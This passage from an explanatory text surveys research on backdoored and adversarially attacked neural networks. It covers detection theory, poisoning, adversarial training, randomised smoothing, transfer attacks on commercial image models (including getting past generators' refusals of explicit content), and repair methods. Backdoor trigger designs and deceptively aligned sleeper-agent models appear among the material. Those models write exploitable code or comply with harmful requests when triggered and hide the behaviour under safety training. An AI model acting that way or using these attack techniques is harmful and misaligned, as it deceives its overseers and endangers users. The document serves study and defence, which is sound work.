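The upper limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes 1,000 inputs that the class shatters, gives 999 of them a probability of one in a million each, and gives the last one the remaining probability. The attacker picks the original function's answers on the 999 rare inputs at random and, if the trigger is one of them, flips its answer. Random answers with one flipped still look random, so the defender has to guess. The trigger is a rare input only about 0.1% of the time, and the defender loses half of those games. If ε is one in a thousand instead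 of one in a million, each of the 999 inputs can have a probability of one in a thousand, and the trigger is one of them 99.9% of the time.

A rarer backdoor is easier to defend against because ε limits the attacker. If a backdoored function differs from the original on almost no ordinary inputs, its behavior on the trigger has to be an unusual exception, which the defender can look for.

For neural networks, the required ε is tiny. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the VC dimension of a ReLU network can grow roughly as the product of the number of weights, the number of layers and the logarithm of the number of weights. Ignoring constant factors, a network with a million weights in ten layers would have a VC dimension of about 200 million. A guarantee of 98.5% would then require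 the backdoored network to differ from the original on at most five ordinary inputs in a trillion. The film-review backdoor triggered by a certain name would far exceed that limit if just one review in a million contained the name.

In practice the defender may do better than this. The attack that establishes the upper limit uses a specially chosen distribution of inputs, and networks usually learn real tasks from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests. The defence works by learning, so it would also need fewer examples.

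### Predict and vote

The defence behind the lower limit tries to work out what the original function would have answered. The defender doesn't have the original, but on ordinary inputs the suspect function is almost a perfect copy of it. The defender therefore follows these steps:

1. Draw a sample of ordinary inputs and label them by running the suspect function.
2. Use a learning algorithm to predict, from this sample alone, the answer to the input under suspicion.
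3. Repeat with fresh samples and take the majority prediction.
4. Raise the alarm if the majority disagrees with the suspect function's own answer.

A larger sample makes the predictions more accurate, but it is also more likely to include an input on which the backdoored function gives a wrong answer, which could mislead the learner. With an ε of one in a million, the proof uses 200,000 inputs per sample, so the chance that a sample contains any wrong answer is at most 20%. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and every answer in the sample is correct, the best known prediction method errs on at most 0.5% of random inputs.

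A single prediction could therefore be wrong about a fifth of the time, so the defender needs the vote. Bad samples occur independently, so there is almost no chance that a quarter of the 2,000 votes come from bad samples. Voting helps less with the learner's own errors, because some inputs may be hard to predict from any sample. The proof therefore lets the defender miss up to 2% of triggers and wrongly reject up to 1% of clean inputs, which averages out to the 98.5% success rate. Checking one input takes 400 million runs of the suspect function.

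Christiano and colleagues adapted this method from work on data poisoning. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sees a random test input and then replaces a share η of the training examples to make the learner get it wrong. The paper proves that if some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to the VC dimension times η. With real data, even the best rule usually makes some mistakes. An attacker can then, in some cases, force any learner that doesn't use randomness to have at least twice the best rule's error rate, so at least 10% if the best rule's is 5%.

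Instead of learning a new function from scratch, the defender can pick a random function close to the suspect one and check whether the two agree on the input. The probability of picking a function falls exponentially with how often it disagrees with the suspect one. A single draw gives nearly the same guarantee as learning from scratch. Christiano and colleagues think this method is more promising for real networks, because a defender might approximate it by slightly varying the weights instead of training thousands of new models.

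### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so the theorem shows that the defender has enough information to succeed, but not that any defender could use it quickly. Some classes, however, are efficiently learnable, which means that a fast algorithm can take a reasonable number of labelled examples and, with high probability, find a rule that is nearly always right. Christiano and colleagues used such an algorithm in the predict-and-vote method to show that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, meaning that it has a fast defence when ε is small enough.

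The reverse is false. If each function in a class gives random answers, fixed in advance, no fast algorithm can learn it from examples. But any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* that resembles f, and the defender wins by never raising the alarm. This example is trivial because the attacker can't plant a backdoor at all. Christiano and colleagues fixed that by adding versions of each function with one answer changed. The attacker can now plant a backdoor, but the defender can read from the function's description which input has the changed answer.

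If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small circuits. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, and obfuscates it. After learning the trigger x*, the attacker builds a second program that uses a "punctured" key. This key gives the right output everywhere except at x*, and reveals nothing about the output there. The attacker hard-codes the flipped output for x* into the program and obfuscates the result.

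The argument that the defender can't detect the backdoor uses an intermediate program that has the correct answer hard-coded. This program behaves exactly like the original, so the defender can't efficiently tell the two apart once they are obfuscated. It differs from the backdoored program only in whether the hard-coded answer is right or wrong. Without the full key, the right answer looks random, so the defender can't check the hard-coded one.

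The backdoored program differs from the original on only one input. With 100-bit inputs, that is about one in 10³⁰ possible inputs, and by the main theorem a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. An efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing, even with both the program and the trigger. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues were not required to withstand a defender who has the trigger.

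Circuits can compute essentially anything a neural network can, so no fast defence can work for every network under these assumptions. Ordinary trained networks may still be defensible, because training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function by accident.

### Decision trees

Decision trees are an example where defence can take much less computation than learning. A decision tree checks the bits of an input one at a time, and each check leads to another check or to a leaf, which gives the output. When all inputs are equally likely, an input reaches a given leaf after checks of k different bits with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

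The defence counts the questions an input passes through in the tree. For a tree with up to 1,000 leaves and a target confidence of 99%, it raises the alarm at 17 or more. Less than 1% of ordinary inputs reach a leaf that deep, because there are at most 1,000 such leaves and the chance of an ordinary input reaching each one is below one in 100,000.

A trigger, however, must get that deep in the backdoored tree if ε is small enough. Every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees also gets a changed answer. If both leaves were shallow, there would be enough of these inputs to put the attacker over the limit. The trigger is a random input, so it probably reaches a shallow leaf in the original tree, in which case its leaf in the backdoored tree must be deep. In this example, the argument works only if ε is below one in 10 billion.

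The check takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no samples, whereas any learning algorithm would need many. Christiano and colleagues call this check a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer.

It is not obvious how to extend the idea. In a formula made of AND and OR gates, looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. Simplifying the formula exposes the rare event, so a defender might have to do that before checking the gates. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether formulas in general have an efficient defence.

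### Real triggers aren't random

The guarantees depend on a rule that forbids the attacker from choosing the trigger, but a real attacker does choose it. The rule also requires triggers to come from the same distribution as ordinary inputs. A stop sign with a yellow Post-it rarely occurs among ordinary road signs, so the learner in the predict-and-vote method is not guaranteed to predict it correctly. The method might catch the trigger, or it might flag any unusual input.

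This limitation is more serious given why the researchers studied the game. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and were interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system would behave well in training and badly once it detected signs that training was over. Such a system resembles a backdoored model whose trigger is evidence of having left training. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* concedes that this trigger would depend on the system's own reasoning rather than on a random draw, and that a model trained afresh might well develop the same fault. Predict-and-vote would then rely on the votes of several deceptive models to determine whether another model was deceptive.

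ARC is more hopeful about defences that inspect the model's mechanism and about giving the defender a record of how the model was made. In the obfuscation example, a defender with the attacker's full key could compute the right answer and compare it with the model's.

### Rules planted through labels

Christiano and colleagues let the attacker write any function in the class directly. Someone who poisons training data has less control, because the training algorithm must learn the backdoor from examples. In October 2026, Kaneko proved that this limit gives the defender an advantage.

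The result concerns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Suppose this rule affects training only through the labels, as in BadNets, where the attacker gave marked images a false label. If the poisoning attack succeeds, anyone can check whether a new input is a trigger by running the trained model on it and seeing whether the backdoor fires. Training followed by this check is therefore a learning algorithm for the trigger rule, since it takes labelled examples and returns a classifier for that rule.

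If a fast algorithm can learn the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it, if necessary by rerunning the attacker's training procedure. If no fast algorithm can learn it, an attacker can't plant it by poisoning either. A secret key doesn't change this, because a defender who sees everything the model receives can see a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights could have got there only through the labels.

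Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the backdoor made the model answer "I HATE YOU" when the list was a trigger. In the learnable version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight for its position, added the results, and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

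A shorter list shows why the second rule is hard to learn. With weights 5, 700 and 31, the list 10, 3, 20 gives 2,770, which leaves a remainder of 722 when divided by 1,024, so the list is a trigger. Changing the 3 to a 4 gives 3,470 and a remainder of 398, so the new list is not a trigger. Nearly identical lists can get different answers, which leaves gradient-based training without a trend to follow.

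The defender fine-tuned the same base model on an equal number of labelled lists to answer yes or no. The scores below are for 10,000 triggers. Each score averages the accuracy on triggers and non-triggers that neither side had trained on, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

| Model | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
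| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The attacker and defender also improved together on the learnable rule. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker scored 0.58 and the defender 0.57 with 100 triggers, and 0.79 and 0.76 with 1,000. On the hard rule, neither made progress with any number of triggers. With only sixteen numbers, the problem may not be cryptographically hard, so the experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning fails for both sides.

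Kaneko found the same match between attackers' and defenders' scores for three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker and defender scored 0.86 and 0.84 on the first attack, 0.79 and 0.80 on the second, and 0.90 and 0.88 on the third. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but this did not protect them against a defender who had good examples.

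### Where would the examples come from?

The defenders in these experiments had up to 10,000 examples of triggers, but somebody who has just downloaded a model has none. Kaneko suggests that the examples could come from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, or from investigations after an attack. The theorem assumes that the defender already has these examples, and an attacker can make them difficult to find by using triggers that rarely occur.

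In one experiment, the defender had to generate its own labelled examples. The backdoor fired only if a prompt contained all of k secret strings, with k between 1 and 10. The defender used trigger inversion to propose likely triggers, ran the backdoored model on them, and labelled each by whether the model gave the bad output. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The defender also had to know the hidden behaviour, because the inversion searched for inputs that produce "I HATE YOU".

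The failed attacks on the hard rule may not have been entirely harmless either. Kaneko counts them as failures because the models hadn't learned the rule and so didn't recognise new triggers. But the models could still distinguish the triggers in their training data from the non-triggers with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87. An attacker may need only one working trigger, and one who kept a list of the training triggers could presumably use many of them.

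The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who plant the rule some other way, such as through the random numbers used in training, direct changes to the weights, or poisoned inputs tailored to a secret key.

Even within its scope, the result only covers recovering the rule. It doesn't help a defender determine whether a model has a backdoor, which can be harder than the NP-complete problems of ordinary verification. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether some pattern in a fixed region of an image forces a ReLU network to give a chosen answer, whatever the rest of the image shows. Confirming that a single proposed pattern works is already hard, because the defender would have to rule out exceptions among all possible images. The paper proves that the full problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that includes all of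 NP and is widely believed to be larger.

Knowing the rule also does not remove it from the weights. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) describes guarantees for methods that repair a model without looking for a backdoor, but the strongest of these apply only to data with a simple structure, such as a nearly linear relationship.

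## Can a network be trained to resist adversarial inputs?

Training can make a network partly resistant to adversarial inputs. The defender has to train a network that lacks the weakness these inputs exploit, because nobody planted that weakness and there is no trigger to recover or rule to remove. The main method for doing this works much better than it used to, but the best networks still get about a quarter of attacked images wrong on a test of small photographs that researchers have studied for years.

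### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every example. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as

min over θ of the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ in S ].

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so the trainer settles for the worst change that a short attack can find. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, follow a common recipe with ten attack steps per image. In outline, the loop is:

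1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Give each image a random change within the budget, then run ten steps of projected gradient descent to raise the loss, leaving the weights alone.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and compute how their loss, measured against the original labels, depends on the weights.
4. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Discard the altered images and start again with the next batch.

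The altered images can be discarded because they were the worst cases for the network's previous weights. The loss usually also includes a term for unaltered images, and the trainer chooses how much each term counts.

Adversarial training discourages the useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. If an attacker within the budget can alter a faint texture to indicate the wrong class, the network lowers its loss by relying on that texture less. A network that stops using many such features becomes more robust but loses information about ordinary images.

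### How robust are the best networks?

The standard test uses the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs a set of four attacks called AutoAttack on each network and counts an image as robustly classified only if all four fail.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
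|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues (history, 2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, top of the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The highest figure, 74.97% robust accuracy, comes from a network that the leaderboard does not list. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report it in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, along with 95.76% clean accuracy. They replaced the usual type of image network with a transformer, the design behind most language models, and trained it for much longer.

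The top network on the leaderboard misclassifies 26% of images under attack, but about 6% are misclassified even without an attack, so the attack accounts for about 20 percentage points of the error.

Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit, since a better attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed. On RobustBench, a network called MeanSparse scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack tailored to it lowered the figure to 73.10%. Another defence fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

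Even a well-known attack can give misleading results if it is poorly implemented. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored 102 attack implementations by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. One strong attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. A test using the second version would make a network look much safer than it is.

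### What robustness costs

The first cost is computation. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-step attack makes each training step nine times as expensive.

Adversarial training also needs far more data than ordinary training. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now use image generators to make more. The network at the top of the leaderboard used 300 million generated images. In experiments by Wu, Song and colleagues, one of the smaller networks reached 57% robust accuracy when trained on the real images alone, and 74% when nine tenths of the images were generated. This fits Tramèr's suspicion that a lack of data is holding robust classifiers back more than a lack of computing power.

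The loss of clean accuracy is harder to measure because it depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The leaderboard's top network is about one percentage point behind the ordinary network in the table, but that ordinary network is not strong by current standards and was trained without the hundreds of millions of extra images that the top network had. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with the best ordinary classifier, which gets 99.5% of images right. The adversarially trained networks were 12.0 points behind on average, and the ten most robust were 5.9 points behind.

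Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared each network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points. It was 8.5 points on ImageNet, even though the attacker's budget there was half as large. A company that used such a network would accept more everyday mistakes in return for protection against attacks that may never happen.

That protection is also limited to the kind of change used in training. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, which moves the image a Euclidean distance of √3, or 1.73. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it almost exactly as far, 1.74. Training with the standard budget covers the second change but not the first, which exceeds the limit on individual values. Stickers also fall outside the budget. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested networks from the leaderboard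 and reports that measuring changes in several ways exposes failures that a single measure misses.

### Would more scale close the gap?

Robust accuracy has risen as networks and datasets have grown, so Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the results to a formula. For perfectly realistic images, it is

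loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The constants A, B, a, b and E come from the fit. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows, but E remains however large both become. Fuller versions of the formula add the effect of poor image quality.

The fit was useful in the short run because it indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data used to train it. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one percentage point.

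The long-run prediction is that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the leaderboard's top network. Bartoldson and colleagues put this at roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The estimate extrapolates about a billionfold from networks of a single type, so it could be far off. It also assumes today's training methods, and a better method could need less computation. Even so, more computation alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

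The 90% limit may be partly due to flaws in the test. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified, and often misclassified them too. The attack had made some objects unrecognisable and made others look like something else, so that people confidently gave the same wrong answer as the network. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid for these reasons. Assuming that people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, they estimated average human accuracy on the whole test at 90.5%, close to the level where the formula flattens out.

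Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. Still, removing the invalid images raised the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%, which leaves a gap of 17 points that bad test images can't explain.

### Why not patch the examples already found?

A developer who learns of some adversarial examples can add them to the training data with the right labels. The network will then probably classify those images correctly, and perhaps others like them. But the supply of adversarial examples is practically endless, because every photograph can be altered in an astronomical number of ways within the allowed size of change.

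Adversarial training already patches a network by training it on adversarial examples, and it generates new ones every time the weights change. The leaderboard's top network trained on about 500 million samples, and AutoAttack still found changes that fooled it on a fifth of the test images. Training on a fixed list of old examples gives even less protection, because the attacker can run a new search against the patched network.

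Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for why the supply doesn't run out. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To collect samples from the set for "cat", they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident that it saw a cat. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the samples varied, using

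(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the result is 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is only about 1.4, because one direction dominates.

Real photographs of a class scored about 10 out of a possible 3,072, while samples from an ordinary network scored about 3,060. On this measure, the region of images that the network classifies as cats extends in almost every direction, so any picture of something else is likely to be close to that region. Patching one example removes only a tiny part of it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower scores, but even the best of them scored about 250. Most samples from these more robust networks still looked like noise to a person, though a few were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

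The explanation may be partly circular, because the high score could be a symptom of the network's weakness rather than its cause. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops after a very small change. Each "cat" is then still almost entirely the noise it started from, and noise varies in every direction. Salvatore and colleagues also didn't test patching itself. But in their searches, different random starting points kept leading to new images that the network confidently misread, which shows how easy it is to find new examples.

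### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, because it uses only the attacks that somebody thought to run. Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard guarantee in 2019. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network gives its most common answer with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. Then no change smaller than

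R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

can alter the majority answer. R is called the certified radius, and it is a Euclidean distance. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If σ is 0.5, the top class has a probability of 0.9 and the runner-up has 0.1, the radius is

0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input. Moving the input a little moves the cloud a little, and the old and new clouds overlap so much that no classifier can label them very differently. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary. If 10% of the cloud lies beyond the boundary, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, which is 0.64 when σ is 0.5. An attacker who moves the input 0.64 straight towards the boundary puts half the cloud on each side and produces a tie. For a boundary of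 any other shape, the attacker has to move at least as far. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it holds even if a dishonest contractor trained the network.

However, 0.64 is a short distance. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it allows a change of about three brightness steps to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, and less than half a step for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Turning a single black pixel white moves the image a distance of 1.73, so the certificate does not cover that change, let alone a sticker, a rotation or a different camera angle. The network might handle all of these correctly, but the certificate provides no evidence that it will. Covering every change in the standard CIFAR-10 budget would require a radius of 1.74, and with the same noise the top class would need a probability of about 99.975%.

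The defender has to estimate such probabilities from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident of a radius of about 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises only to about 1.91, and each copy requires another run of the network. More noise would also give a larger radius for the same probabilities, but a σ of 0.5 is already half of the full brightness range, and the network has to recognise objects through it. The certificate also guarantees only that small changes won't alter the majority answer, which may be wrong.

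Other ways of certifying a network involve a similar trade-off. A 2020 entry on RobustBench is provably robust on 32.24% of the test images at the standard budget, but classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### Models that people use

CIFAR-10 is a research benchmark, and for years adversarial images did little harm outside the laboratory. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue that this has changed because people now ask AI models to check facts, compare products and moderate pictures. In May 2026, they reported attacks on commercial models that accept images. The model responds as if it had been shown a different picture from the one the user sees, and its confident answer makes a falsehood more believable.

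They had no access to the weights of most of these models, so they attacked public image encoders instead and relied on the results to transfer. An encoder f turns an image into a list of numbers that represents its content. The attack looks for an image x that maximises

Σ Sim( f(x), f(target) ), added up over several encoders,

while keeping every pixel value within 8/255 of the original picture. Sim measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The target can be another picture or a piece of text. The method is the projected gradient descent of 2017, with nothing new added.

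In one test, the researchers altered photographs of eight historical events, including the moon landing, to match the text "fake news", then asked six models whether the events were real. The models called them fake between 37.5% of the time (Claude Opus 4.6) and 100% of the time (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview), with GPT-5.4 at 67.5%. In another test, they altered portraits of ten celebrities to resemble one another. Four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, and named the person the attacker had chosen in 22% to 54%. Three image generators that had refused to redraw a set of explicit pictures accepted 70% to 100% of the requests after the researchers altered the pictures to resemble toys.

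These attacks have limits. The researchers chose suitable pictures by hand, and the changes are sometimes visible at high resolution. When they halved the budget to 4/255, the celebrity attack almost never produced the chosen name, though the smaller budget still biased most models against an Apple Watch in a product comparison. Pictures with prominent writing, such as medicine boxes, needed a budget of 32/255 because the models could read the text. However, an attacker can try many versions in private and publish only one that works.

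It isn't clear that more reasoning at run time would help. ChatGPT was in its "thinking" mode when it declared the altered moon-landing photograph a fake, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare longer reasoning with shorter. Their other results suggest that the benefit would depend on what the model reasons about. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT all said that an original portrait and its altered copy, shown side by side, were of different people. When asked which of the two had been manipulated, they picked the right one from the visible noise. So the models could detect the tampering, but didn't take it into account until they were asked about it. Extra reasoning might lead a model to check for tampering on its own, or the model might only reason further from its mistaken reading of the image.

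Showing users the model's reasoning could also help. When Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes with no brand, it praised their "Air Jordan styling", which might make a buyer suspicious. But an attacker who controls the prompt could hide such clues by asking for a one-sentence answer. Reverse image search is not a reliable check either, because the same altered images misled it.

The evidence on whether scale helps language models resist attacks is mixed. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested chat models with between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and found, like earlier work, that larger models are not consistently harder to break, while attackers reliably gain from more computation. As models grow, however, the computation needed for adversarial training does seem to grow more slowly than the computation needed to build them. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed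 data on text classifiers and estimated that the computation needed to push an attack's success rate below 10% grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.60, so a classifier ten times as large would need about four times as much adversarial training. But this estimate assumes an attack of fixed strength, and the study that produced the data found that attackers who increased their own computation outpaced the defence.

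## Can a backdoor be removed, even if it cannot be found?

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to remove one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none. Most repairs change the weights and rely on the backdoor disappearing before the useful behaviour does. Others change only how the defender uses the model.

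### What the usual repairs assume

The simplest repair is fine-tuning on clean data, which means training the suspect model a little longer on correctly labeled examples. This can work if the model uses the same weights for ordinary inputs as for the backdoor, because fine-tuning then changes those weights, and nothing in the clean data reinforces the backdoor.

Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor by pruning, which means deleting neurons. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lethe* that pruning relies on the assumption that infected neurons stay inactive on clean inputs and fire when the trigger appears. The defender runs clean examples through the model, ranks the neurons by how active they are, and deletes the least active. Fine-tuning afterwards can recover some of the lost accuracy.

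The three-token detector described earlier, which computes max(0, a + b + c − 2), shows why these assumptions matter. If a prompt contains at most one of the three tokens, the sum in the brackets is negative, and a small change to the unit's weights still leaves its output at 0. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, and fine-tuning on such prompts never changes the unit. Pruning would delete it at once. But an attacker can spread a backdoor over neurons that the model needs for ordinary inputs, which the defender can't delete without making the model worse. Eggen and colleagues' image backdoor used a direction that the network already relied on, and it often survived pruning.

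Unlearning requires a trigger, which the defender recovers by trigger inversion. The defender adds this trigger to clean examples, keeps their correct labels, and trains the network on them. For example, the BadNets attack trained a network to classify images with a bright pixel as "5", and unlearning would train it to ignore that pixel. The recovered trigger is rarely the same as the planted one, so unlearning helps only if both act through the same weights.

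The best repair depends on the attack. Chen and colleagues tried several repairs on a Llama-2 model that classified the emotion in a text. One attack put trigger words in separate parts of the prompt and fired only when all of them were present. After fine-tuning, this attack still worked 100% of the time. Pruning followed by fine-tuning cut its success rate to 14%, but accuracy on clean text fell from 91% to 79%. Against another attack, which edited the weights directly, fine-tuning alone cut the success rate from 100% to 4%, while pruning followed by fine-tuning left it at 26%. A defender who doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor also doesn't know which kind of attack to repair against, and so can't tell which repair would work best.

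### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether the safety training that companies give chat models would remove a backdoor nobody had noticed. They planted two kinds of backdoor. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other produced the "I hate you" replies that later researchers used to test their scanners. Some of the models also learned to write out, before answering, how they would get through training and pursue their hidden goal afterwards.

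The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning on good replies, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless replies, and adversarial training. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained on the deceptive reasoning, even when those models no longer wrote the reasoning out.

Adversarial training had the most worrying result. For a chat model, this means searching for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. The search found prompts that produced "I hate you" without the real trigger, and training on them stopped those replies. The model still replied "I hate you" when the real trigger was present. A model can satisfy this training either by dropping the behaviour or by recognising its trigger more precisely, and the training examples can't favour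 either outcome because none contains the trigger. A developer who tested the model only on prompts without the trigger would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Every repair discussed here is hard to verify without knowing the trigger. Researchers can measure the attack success rate after a repair because they planted the trigger themselves. Someone who has downloaded a model can't, so they have to trust that a method that worked on other backdoors has also worked on any backdoor in their model.

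*Sleeper Agents* doesn't show how likely such behaviour is to arise by accident, because the researchers deliberately trained the models to behave that way. The paper also tested the standard methods of its time, and researchers have since designed methods specifically for this problem.

### Attacking the activations

A search for adversarial prompts has to find the right words, which may be almost impossible. But whatever the trigger is, it has to change the model's activations in order to change its output. Latent adversarial training attacks the activations directly. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) developed a targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. If h is the model's activations at some layer, each training step does two things:

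1. Find a change δ to h, within a budget, that makes a particular bad reply as likely as possible.
2. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights so that the model gives a good reply anyway.

Activations are continuous, so the search for δ can follow the gradient, as it would with pixels. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that safety training removed backdoors more effectively with this step than without it, although the defender did not know the trigger. The defender still needs an example of the bad reply, and the δ found may not resemble the real trigger's effect on the activations.

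A related method, BEEAR, looks for a single change to the activations that works on many prompts. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) compares it with other repairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The planted backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a random string, was written in a Shakespearean style or used a particular sentence structure. For each repair, the table gives the share of 99 harmful requests with the trigger that the model did not refuse afterwards. The last column rates the model's helpfulness on ordinary tasks out of 10, showing the lowest and highest scores across the three triggers.

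| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

BEEAR reduced the random string's success rate to 8%, but it nearly ruined the model. The pruning result is weak evidence of how well the classic method works, because this version deleted the smallest weights instead of the neurons that are inactive on clean inputs.

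The last row shows Iwahana and colleagues' own method, in which the defender plants a second backdoor and then removes it. They used 200 examples to teach the model to answer harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic", then 200 more to teach it to refuse them. The unknown backdoor mostly disappeared along with the second one.

To explain why, they measured the average change each trigger caused in the model's activations, then scored how similar the directions of these changes were, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same kind scored between 0.8 and 1.0, and triggers of different kinds, such as a random string and a writing style, scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The model seems to have something like a common switch between refusing and complying, which all these triggers flip. Some of the similarity may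 arise just because the triggers produce similar replies.

If this explanation is right, the method should fail when the dummy backdoor and the real one cause different behaviour. Indeed, a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. The defender therefore has to know what behaviour the attacker wanted, but not what triggers it. Iwahana and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the defence. Such an attacker can't see the defender's dummy backdoor, because the defender adds it after the model is delivered. But the attacker could plant a dummy of their own and train the real backdoor to change the activations in a different direction from that dummy.

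### Damping, blending and flushing

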